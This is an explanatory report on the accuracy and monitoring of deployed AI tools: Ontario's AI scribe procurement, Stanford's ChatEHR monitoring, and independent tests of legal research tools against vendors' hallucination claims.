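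A larger study in the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI scribes with human note-takers. According to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026), 30 raters judged notes on five standard primary care cases from 11 AI scribes and 18 people. The AI scribes' notes scored lower, and UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as their weakest points.

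### Why the errors did not matter to the score

The evaluators marked the 20 approved vendors down for accuracy, giving them an average of 12 out of 20. That tied for the vendors' second-lowest percentage on any criterion in the table below. The low marks had little effect because accuracy was worth so few points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
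| Privacy and legal controls, without bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, and no criterion had a minimum of its own. The security row combines 63 points for controls such as encryption with 30 for documents such as risk assessments and outside audits. A vendor with zero for accuracy, for bias and for the security controls could therefore still reach

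530 − 20 − 10 − 63 = 437.

Losing the 30 points for security documents as well would leave 407, which is still 36 above the pass mark.

The pass mark was 70% of the total, so a vendor could lose 159 points and still pass. Presence in Ontario was also worth 159 points, so a company with no presence there needed full marks on everything else, including accuracy. A local company could score zero for the accuracy of its notes, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass.

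The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the extra weight but accepted the minimums, which matter more. With a pass mark of 70% and no minimums, a vendor can score zero on any criterion worth up to 30% of the total and still pass, so raising accuracy from 4% to 20% would not have forced vendors to produce accurate notes. A high enough minimum would. If Supply Ontario had required 70% for accuracy, the same share as it required overall, vendors would have needed 14 of the 20 points. The approved vendors averaged 12, so at least one would have failed.

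Supply Ontario argued against changing the weights, saying that the mandatory requirements in the qualifying stage also covered these subjects. But vendors satisfied those requirements by declaring that they met them. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certificate, and five submitted no risk and privacy assessments. Vendors only had to describe their procedures for controlling bias, such as errors with unfamiliar accents, and did not have to submit test results.

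Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, consider this dependence on vendors' own statements the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they point out that doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions and privacy. Vescera (2026) reports in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who do not appear to exist, which is a reason to be wary of vendors' statements.

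### The government's and doctors' replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and that doctors make the final decisions. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes him as saying that the scribes were not in operational use. The audit's examples did come from the procurement test, but Supply Ontario had approved those same 20 vendors, and doctors had been able to buy from them for a year. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, said that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment. According to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein, officials told journalists that they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians who use scribes. That is weak reassurance unless somebody was looking for harm, because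 a patient whose record lists the wrong drug may be harmed months later, under a doctor who has no reason to suspect the scribe.

Several doctors and consultants objected that the tests dated from 2024 and that the models had improved greatly since. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was not news that scribes of that period hallucinated, and complained that the audit examined procurement rather than current use. The models probably have improved, and the audit cannot show how accurate today's scribes are. But the approval rests on the same 2024 tests, so the objection weakens it too. Supply Ontario could run the two recordings through the current versions at little cost to check whether they now name the right drug.

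Later evidence suggests that errors remain common. Fox and colleagues ran the three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, which gave 565 notes. They used language models to propose errors, then had two other models try to refute each one that seemed important. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on what counted as a failure. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a scribe is "95% accurate" without knowing how errors were defined.

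Nearly all the defenders replied that doctors must check every note. Ontario's rules support them, since CPSO holds physicians accountable for everything in the record. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that a doctor should review a scribe's note as if a medical student had written it. Holding doctors accountable settles who is to blame for an uncorrected error, but it doesn't show how many errors they correct.

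### How many errors doctors catch

Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in a text and counting how many the reviewers find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published results. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and about the same share of omissions. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words, an easier task than noticing missing facts, found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%.

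Reviewers in such experiments generally read about patients they have never met, whereas a doctor who signs a scribe's note was at the consultation. This should help the doctor catch errors, particularly if they read the note straight away. It probably helps more with a wrong drug, which the doctor can see in the note, than with an omission such as the patient's low mood, which the doctor has to remember without a prompt. The most common failure in Ontario's tests, missing mental-health details, was of this harder kind.

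Some studies of human review are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-takers in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors may be easier to catch in dictation, because the doctor knows what each sentence should say and a misheard word often turns it into nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. Still, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed the only invented item in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, while the least experienced physician left it in.

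Unaided doctors in the same study also left things out. The researchers found six omissions in the model's drafts and checked the notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same patients. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had omitted the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not very important, but it could also mean that a doctor checking the draft would not notice they were missing.

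Doctors' checking varies a great deal in ordinary practice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing figures for 960 notes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and the average share changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% by physician. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited, though an unedited note may be a correct one that the doctor read carefully. Bala (2026) reports that 94.7% of the notes in the pilot were free of serious errors, but one wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed.

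Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey did not show whether clinicians were skipping only the safe parts or had become careless. If trust does reduce checking, government approval could make doctors less careful with approved products.

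If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, about the rate in the Davis pilot, and doctors catch half of them, 2.5% of signed notes would be seriously wrong. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is about one every two working days. On these assumptions, review is well worth doing, but it only halves the number of serious errors. The choice of scribe matters just as much, and Supply Ontario gave accuracy 4% of the marks when making that choice. Lawyers who file AI-drafted documents have the same duty to check them, and courts keep finding that some did not.

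The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this was feasible. The requirement would create a record of who confirmed each note, but a click is poor evidence that the doctor read it. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, and at first this made almost no difference to what they did.

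### Trials of scribes in use

Doctors adopt scribes mainly to save time and reduce exhaustion, and randomised trials have tested whether scribes do either. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or neither for two months from November 2024. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

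The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which lowers the average saving. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, the saving in those visits was about a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5). Even that is far below what Ontario's doctors had heard. The Ontario Medical Association's page *5 things physicians should know about AI scribe technology* cites a province-funded study in which six scribes cut documentation time by an average of 70% to 90%.

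Scores for burnout and workload improved in both groups with a scribe, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports similar findings from a stepped-wedge trial, in which every participant eventually receives the tool, at a randomly assigned time. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day and clinicians felt less exhausted, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, apparently about the same trial, reports that 66 clinicians took part in three waves of 22.

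That saving amounts to 1.8 hours in a five-day week. Crawford put the saving for Ontario's doctors at about five hours a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a smaller saving than the trial did, 16 minutes of documentation time a day, from a non-randomised study of five US hospitals. Ontario's family doctors may have more paperwork to save on, but people also tend to overestimate time savings when asked.

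The time saved is small, which limits how much more checking anyone can ask doctors to do. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 0.36 hours a day is about one minute per patient. That figure already accounts for the checking clinicians did in the trial, so one extra minute on each note would use it up. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A doctor might still want a scribe that saves no time, because it lets the doctor look at the patient instead of the screen. But policymakers probably can't count on both large time savings and thorough review.

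The trials provide much less evidence about safety. The Los Angeles physicians reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point frequency scale) and one mild adverse event. These figures include only errors that a physician noticed. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) compared two scribes by having 160 clinicians use them in random order, and they too measured burnout, satisfaction and time. Researchers would have to follow patients, as the Kenyan trial did, to learn whether the errors clinicians miss harm anyone.

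### Monitoring after approval

Once a vendor was on Ontario's list, the main check on its notes was the doctor reading them. OntarioMD issued guidelines for this review. When scoring bids, Supply Ontario gave vendors some credit, under the heading of clinical format, for monitoring the accuracy of their own products. Its contracts now require a yearly outside audit report, but the audit covers data security and would not reveal that an AI scribe confuses two drugs. The Auditor General of Ontario does not describe any provincial measurement of how accurate the notes are in ordinary use, and does not explicitly ask for it in any of the five recommendations on scribes.

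England has somewhat stricter rules. In April 2025, its National Health Service told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices with the medicines and devices regulator. It also requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy. Canada's medical device rules generally do not cover scribes, as a participant noted at the meeting summarised in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

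Ontario could monitor accuracy with data that AI scribes already produce. The differences between a draft and the signed note show what the doctor corrected, and a sudden rise in corrected drug names after an update would be an early warning of a problem. To find errors that doctors miss, reviewers would have to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, which requires patients' consent and keeping the recordings long enough. Ontario could also replay a fixed set of test conversations after each update, which would not require patients or their data.

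A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, corrected one of the faults in Ontario's process by having outside advisers help test the vendors and watch live demonstrations. The programme offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe for a year, and by June 2026 it had covered more than 11.5 million consultations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an independent evaluation found that about 90% of clinicians considered the scribe valuable and about 80% reported a significant fall in mental load. These results matter because many doctors are exhausted by paperwork, but the ratings, like the thumbs-up that Penda's clinicians gave AI Consult, leave out mistakes that the doctor did not notice.

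## Hospitals that monitor their own language model tools

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, looks for errors that its clinicians have not reported in ChatEHR, a tool that answers questions about a patient's medical record. Its staff built the tool and keep its logs, so they can compare each answer with the record. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough for AI of this kind. Many hospitals have had few other ways of finding errors. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer at a large academic centre recalls that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was an annual check.

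### What ChatEHR does

A patient's record can contain thousands of entries, and much of it is free text that clinicians have to read before a visit. To use Stanford's first language model tool, launched in January 2024, clinicians had to copy and paste from the record. ChatEHR supplies the record to the model directly. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of using it. Clinicians can ask questions in a chat window inside the record, such as requesting a summary of the patient's heart problems. They can also use "automations", which apply fixed instructions to many records at once. Seven were in use, including one that looks for infections after surgery and one that finds patients who might benefit from hospice care.

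Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025. Within three months, 1,075 people had watched the training video, become routine users and run more than 23,000 sessions. By July 2026 there were over 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a page by the group that leads the work.

### Tests before launch

An automation does one known task, so staff can test it on real records for which clinicians have already decided the right answer. In one early pilot, physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic found two-thirds of the model's pre-visit summaries usable, but in another, nurses found only one in eight of its shift summaries usable.

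The chat was harder to test because nobody knew what users would ask. To choose among three versions of the model's standing instructions, a physician scored the model's answers to five questions about each of ten patients under each version, 150 answers in all. Stanford then let 15 people use the chat in January 2025 and gradually raised the number to about 150. Summaries were a common request, so staff checked all 447 that users had asked for in July. They presented the results to the hospital's executives, who approved the launch.

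For this check, software splits each summary into short passages and finds the parts of the patient's record that most resemble each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then judges whether the record supports the claims in the passage. Shah and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if nothing in the record supports it, and an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it, as when a summary gives a laboratory value of 5.0 and the record has 3.5. After the launch, staff ran the same check on a 10% sample of conversations.

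| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The pilot's error rate was close to the later one, probably because the pilot used questions that clinicians had asked about their own patients. But the same grader produced both sets of figures, so any systematic mistake it makes would appear in both. The grader will count a correct claim as an error if the search misses the passage that supports it. It also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. Clinicians who checked the software that sorts queries by task agreed with it about 70% of the time, but Shah and colleagues report no such figure for the error grader.

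The rate is high if taken at face value. ChatEHR generated 23,633 replies in the 12 weeks after launch, and about 30% were summaries. An average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary works out to roughly 200 such claims a day. Many may be trivial. The most common kinds were events in the wrong order, confused numbers and actions attributed to the wrong person. The harm from an error such as a wrong date can range from none to serious, depending on the summary. The grader is also instructed to rate the worst harm each summary could cause, from none to death. Those ratings would be more useful to a hospital than the counts, but the published results contain only the counts.

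### How Stanford estimated the savings

Shah and colleagues estimate first-year savings of $6 million. For the chat, they multiply 100 daily users by three queries each, ten minutes saved per query and a physician's median pay of $120 an hour, which comes to $6,000 a day, or $2.2 million over 365 days. The ten minutes is an assumption. Users also have to verify the answers, and if the net saving were three minutes per query, the chat would save about $660,000 a year.

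The largest estimate for an automation already in use is $2.4–3.3 million a year in extra revenue. The automation finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, which frees beds for sicker people. The estimate is based on 1,700 transfers a year. Staff would otherwise review about 120 charts a day by hand and would presumably find some of the same patients, so only the additional transfers are a benefit of the software.

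The hospice automation is credited with saving 6,570 hours a year, or 18 hours a day. This figure may come from the chart screening described on Shah Lab's page, in which the automation screens 600 charts a day to find between 10 and 40 eligible patients. If nobody was reading 600 charts a day before, the hospital has gained a new service that may well be worthwhile, but it has not freed 18 hours of staff time a day. A more direct measure is the backlog at the referral centre, which Shah Lab reports fell from five days to two.

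### The monitoring scheme

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors its language model tools and its older predictive models. Each system has a written plan that specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. The measures cover system integrity, performance and impact.

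System integrity means that the software runs and receives the right data. Staff log response times, failed requests and the number of records processed. They also re-extract some test patients' records and compare them with the earlier copies, which can reveal that a change elsewhere in the hospital's software has cut off part of the data. Engineers are responsible for system integrity, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the scheme by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

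Data scientists and specialists in clinical information systems are responsible for performance, which means that the output is correct. When an automation recommends a patient for a service, a clinician reviews the recommendation and records whether they agree. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice recommendations. In the conference talk *Trust but verify* (2025), Keyes explained that a rise in disagreement suggests something has changed, such as how clinicians write their notes, and the team then investigates and may adjust the instructions. Staff also rerun an automation's test set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model behind it. The acceptable level of agreement depends on the task. The infection screen is meant to flag too many patients rather than miss one, so the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of its alerts.

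A tool has impact when somebody acts on its output and patients or staff benefit. Business analysts and the department that uses the tool monitor this. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care, 20% were referred to it. A low impact figure may have nothing to do with the model. According to OwnYourAI, a review of a model that classifies patients' risk of peripheral artery disease (a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs) found that measures of how staff used the results were below their thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow, and more of these patients then had the recommended examinations.

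The clearest example of monitoring that counted against a language model is the monthly hallucination report for August 2025. GPT-4o mini had a much higher hallucination rate than the other two models that ChatEHR used, and the team recommended replacing it. Monitoring can also support expansion. A review of the hospice automation after its pilot led Stanford to extend its use.

Keyes and colleagues intend such findings to lead to decisions to update, modify or shut down a system. According to OwnYourAI, Stanford would consider retraining or retiring a model if its performance fell outside 75–125%, apparently of the expected level. A hospital can switch off a tool only if staff can still do the work themselves, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

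The scheme has gaps even at Stanford. The transfer automation, which accounts for the largest revenue estimate, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before consistently collecting clinicians' verdicts. For the other automations, those verdicts mostly concern patients whom the software flagged. An 81% agreement rate on hospice recommendations doesn't show how many eligible patients are among the 560 or more whom the software passed over each day. Even if staff read 100 of those charts at random and found no eligible patient, the software could still be missing about 17 patients a day, by the rule of three. The test set helps somewhat because it can include eligible patients whom the software should find, but staff have to update it as the patients and the way clinicians write change.

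Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is also expensive, and departments may disagree about what counts as success. Stanford has data scientists in its IT department and researchers to advise them. A small hospital that buys a finished product may have neither, and may not even have access to the logs.

### Monitoring a tool with no single task

Hospitals developed their monitoring methods for models with one task. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produces a risk score for each patient, and the hospital later learns whether the patient developed sepsis. The model was trained on a particular group of patients, so it tends to become less accurate as the hospital's patients come to differ from that group. Staff therefore know what to measure and what kind of decline to expect.

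Neither holds for the ChatEHR chat. Two good summaries of the same record can differ in almost every sentence, so there is no single right answer to compare them with. The model's developers did not train it on Stanford's patients, so there is no original patient group from which the current one could drift. The model can still get worse, for instance if its supplier changes it or clinicians begin to ask longer questions. There are also far too many tasks to monitor separately. Shah and colleagues sorted users' queries into 849 kinds of medical task. Only ten of the 20 most common matched any of the 121 tasks in the catalogue of MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks.

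Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring tools by capability, meaning a general function that many tasks share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. A hospital would combine the results from every tool that uses the same model to summarise, such as those for discharge notes, records of consultations and instructions to patients. In their hypothetical example, each of these three tools occasionally omits information, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. The combined cases show that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and a single change to how the software prepares the input fixes all three tools.

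Combining results from several tools can reveal a fault that is hard to detect in any one of them. Suppose staff check 300 summaries a month from each of three tools and normally find a serious omission in 1% of them, or about three per tool. If a fault doubles the rate in all three tools, each will have about six, but chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in 12, so the increase is unlikely to alarm anyone. The combined count rises from nine to 18, and chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about one month in 200.

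Combining the counts loses its advantage if the fault affects only one tool. For example, one tool's monthly omissions might rise from three to nine while the other two tools stay at three. Chance would produce nine or more omissions in that tool about one month in 260, so its own count gives a clear warning. The combined count would be 15, and chance would produce 15 or more about one month in 24. A hospital therefore needs both the separate and combined counts, which it can take from the same reviews.

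Kellogg and colleagues accept that high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks, still need their own monitoring. Validating the model graders separately for each capability would also be slow and costly. Their proposal has no results from a hospital yet, but Stanford already does something similar. Stanford's check on summaries covers all departments, and Keyes said in the talk that his team looks for known kinds of failure across many tools because it cannot test every task.

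### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Another approach uses clinicians' ratings to predict where they will be dissatisfied with the tool. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a chat tool at an unnamed academic medical centre. Most of the researchers work at Stanford, and the tool's description closely matches ChatEHR. Of 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, only 1,196 had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and test queries left 878 rated queries, and users had rejected a third of the answers to these.

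The researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the risk of rejection before the tool wrote its answer. The model used the text of the query, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would reply. They fitted it on the first eight weeks of ratings, chose its settings on the next four, and tested it on the following 19, retraining it each week. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen rejected query a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The statistical model scored 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), while GPT-4.1, asked to make the same prediction, did barely better than guessing.

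The tool could withhold an answer or attach a warning when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Users rejected 168 of the 427 rated queries in the test period.

| Risk threshold | Queries flagged | Rejected answers caught | Accepted answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 22 (13%) | 3 |
| 0.565 | 135 | 80 (48%) | 55 |
| 0.365 | 263 | 138 (82%) | 125 |
| 0.206 | 346 | 158 (94%) | 188 |
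| 0.102 | 415 | 167 (99%) | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the highest threshold to withhold answers and the two lowest to trigger warnings or extra checks. The highest flags few enough queries to be usable, but it misses most rejections. The lowest catches 99% of rejections, but only by flagging 97% of all queries. A warning on every query would work about as well, and clinicians would soon stop reading it, as clinicians at Penda did with their red alerts.

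Rejection is also an imperfect sign of error. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Perhaps physicians need more detail, while a general overview is enough for the nurse practitioners' work. Or the nurse practitioners may have received equally faulty summaries and not noticed. Nobody checked the answers against the records, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

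The uncertainty matters because the prediction depends mostly on who is asking. The model scored 0.715 without the text of the query and 0.618 with the text alone. In cardiology, such a system would probably attach warnings to queries from physicians, who already find mistakes, and not to queries from nurse practitioners, even if the answers contained the same errors.

Those who rate answers are not typical users either. Residents (doctors in specialist training) use the tool often but seldom rate it, while nurses rate it more than most. The ratings are still consistent with Stanford's hallucination report in one respect, as users rejected 47% of the answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. The two models may have received different kinds of query, so the gap may not be due to the models alone. If this tool was ChatEHR, the ratings also show that GPT-4o mini kept answering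 clinicians for some time after the August findings.

Written comments are more useful to developers than ratings. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analyses 107 comments on a tool that writes clinical notes. Clinicians reported that the tool attributed statements to the wrong person. The developers rewrote its instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and these complaints almost stopped. Reports of errors fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December. This is good evidence that the developers fixed the attribution fault, but the error rate may have fallen by less than the reports did, because clinicians may also have tired of reporting.

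### Checking every answer

The clinician has usually read a sampled summary long before Stanford's staff find an error in it. Sampling can improve later answers, but the current patient is protected only if the clinician catches the error. Shah and colleagues expect users to check less as they get used to the tool, and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents.

Experts check individual answers from CataractBot, a chatbot in India that answers questions about cataract surgery. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues) covers 24 weeks in which 318 patients and people accompanying them sent 1,992 messages. Seven experts verified 91.71% of the responses and rated 84.52% of the medical answers as accurate. Hallucinations were negligible, so most of the faulty answers were presumably incomplete or unsuited to the question.

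The experts' corrections also went into the chatbot's knowledge base. As the knowledge base grew, performance improved by 19.02% and the experts had less to do. Some of that improvement could come from experts becoming more lenient over the weeks, but correcting the answer to a common question should help everyone who asks it later. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts to the test sets for its automations, which improves the tests but does not by itself improve the answers.

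Checking every answer suits CataractBot because its users are patients, who often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Lawyers have reviewed every conversation of a legal self-help chatbot for much the same reason. ChatEHR's users are clinicians with the patient's record in front of them, and Stanford, like the sellers of AI scribes, relies on clinicians to verify what they read.

Checking every response takes expert time, and the patient must either wait for the expert or read an answer that the expert may correct later. Both can be a problem on the night before an operation, when someone wants to know whether to take a tablet. Each CataractBot expert had only about 11 responses a week to check. But ChatEHR produced about 2,000 replies a week in its first months, as many as the messages CataractBot's users sent in 24 weeks. At that rate, Stanford would need about 180 experts, and probably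 more, since checking a summary can mean searching through years of a patient's records.

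## Legal research tools: vendors' accuracy claims, independent tests and court sanctions

Lawyers who use AI tools must check the results, as ChatEHR's users must, but lawyers' mistakes are more likely to become public. Legal arguments cite earlier court decisions, which opponents and judges can look up. When a citation is found to be invented, the judge often writes about it in a public order. More than 2,000 such decisions now serve as unplanned post-deployment monitoring. Some involve products from companies that had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations.

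### What a citation has to do

A cited case must exist, support the claim it is cited for, and still be good law, meaning no later decision or statute has overturned it. For example, a lawyer might ask whether police in California may search a car for identity documents when the driver doesn't produce any. The California Supreme Court allowed limited searches of this kind in *Arturo D.*, then overturned that decision in *People v. Lopez*. A research tool that answers "yes" might cite a case that doesn't exist, cite *Lopez*, which held the opposite, or cite *Arturo D.*, which supports the answer but is no longer good law. In 2024 LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current and cited *Lopez* in support.

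A cited case must also apply to the dispute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should consider the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the proceedings. For example, a judge in Ohio does not have to follow a California decision.

Lexis+ AI and its competitors use retrieval-augmented generation, which means the model answers from documents retrieved from a legal database. Because these documents are real, retrieval should prevent most invented cases, but the model can still write a citation or quotation that appears in none of them. It can also misread a case. Retrieval can also supply outdated law, because the database includes overturned decisions. Search programs choose documents largely by similar wording, so they can rank an overturned decision highly if it addresses the lawyer's exact question.

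### The Stanford study

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, first posted the study in May 2024. They had publicly registered their 202 queries on 22 March, before running them, so they could not pick questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

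Eighty queries were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

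The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without a citation. Another grader scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
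|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis+ AI's, but only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It searches only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. When it did answer in full, it was wrong nearly half the time.

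The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) also examines why the tools failed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. In others, it stated a rule from an overturned case without naming the case. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases marked as overturned, a safeguard that would have made the bad law harder to notice.

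### The vendors' objections

The version posted in May 2024 tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and critics said this was the wrong product to compare with Lexis+ AI. The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests to test AI-Assisted Research. According to LawSites (2024), Thomson Reuters agreed to give them access shortly after the study appeared. They ran the same queries on AI-Assisted Research in late May, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools. They also rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, which barely changed the results.

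Mike Dahn, who leads product management for Westlaw at Thomson Reuters, then objected that the study included types of question the company's customers rarely or never ask. He wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements.

The choice of questions can change a score a lot, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between 90% and 42%. If the tool were right on 90% of ordinary questions, more than half of the Stanford queries would have to be unusual, even if the tool failed all of them (ordinary questions could make up at most 0.42 ÷ 0.9, or about 47%). But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are surely among the least typical of a lawyer's work. Different grading may explain some of the rest, since the researchers did not count a correct answer without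 a citation as accurate. Outsiders cannot check, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions with the 90% figure. Even at 90%, a lawyer who asks ten questions should expect one wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero".

LexisNexis replied that it had since released a better version, and that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. That promise covers only whether a linked case exists, so, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would satisfy it.

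*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) proposes replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. This would make marketing clearer, since a buyer who reads "hallucination-free" as "correct" will check less, and a misdescribed case is harder to spot than an invented one.

### Tests since 2024

Since the Stanford study, LexisNexis has launched Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters has launched CoCounsel Legal (August 2025). LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* warns that the study covers neither product. The 17% and 33% figures therefore describe older tools, although people still quote them as if they described current ones.

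Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, ran the most direct later test. Its *VLAIR* report of October 2025 compares three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work and reference answers to them. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score and the quality of the cited sources for 40%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%.

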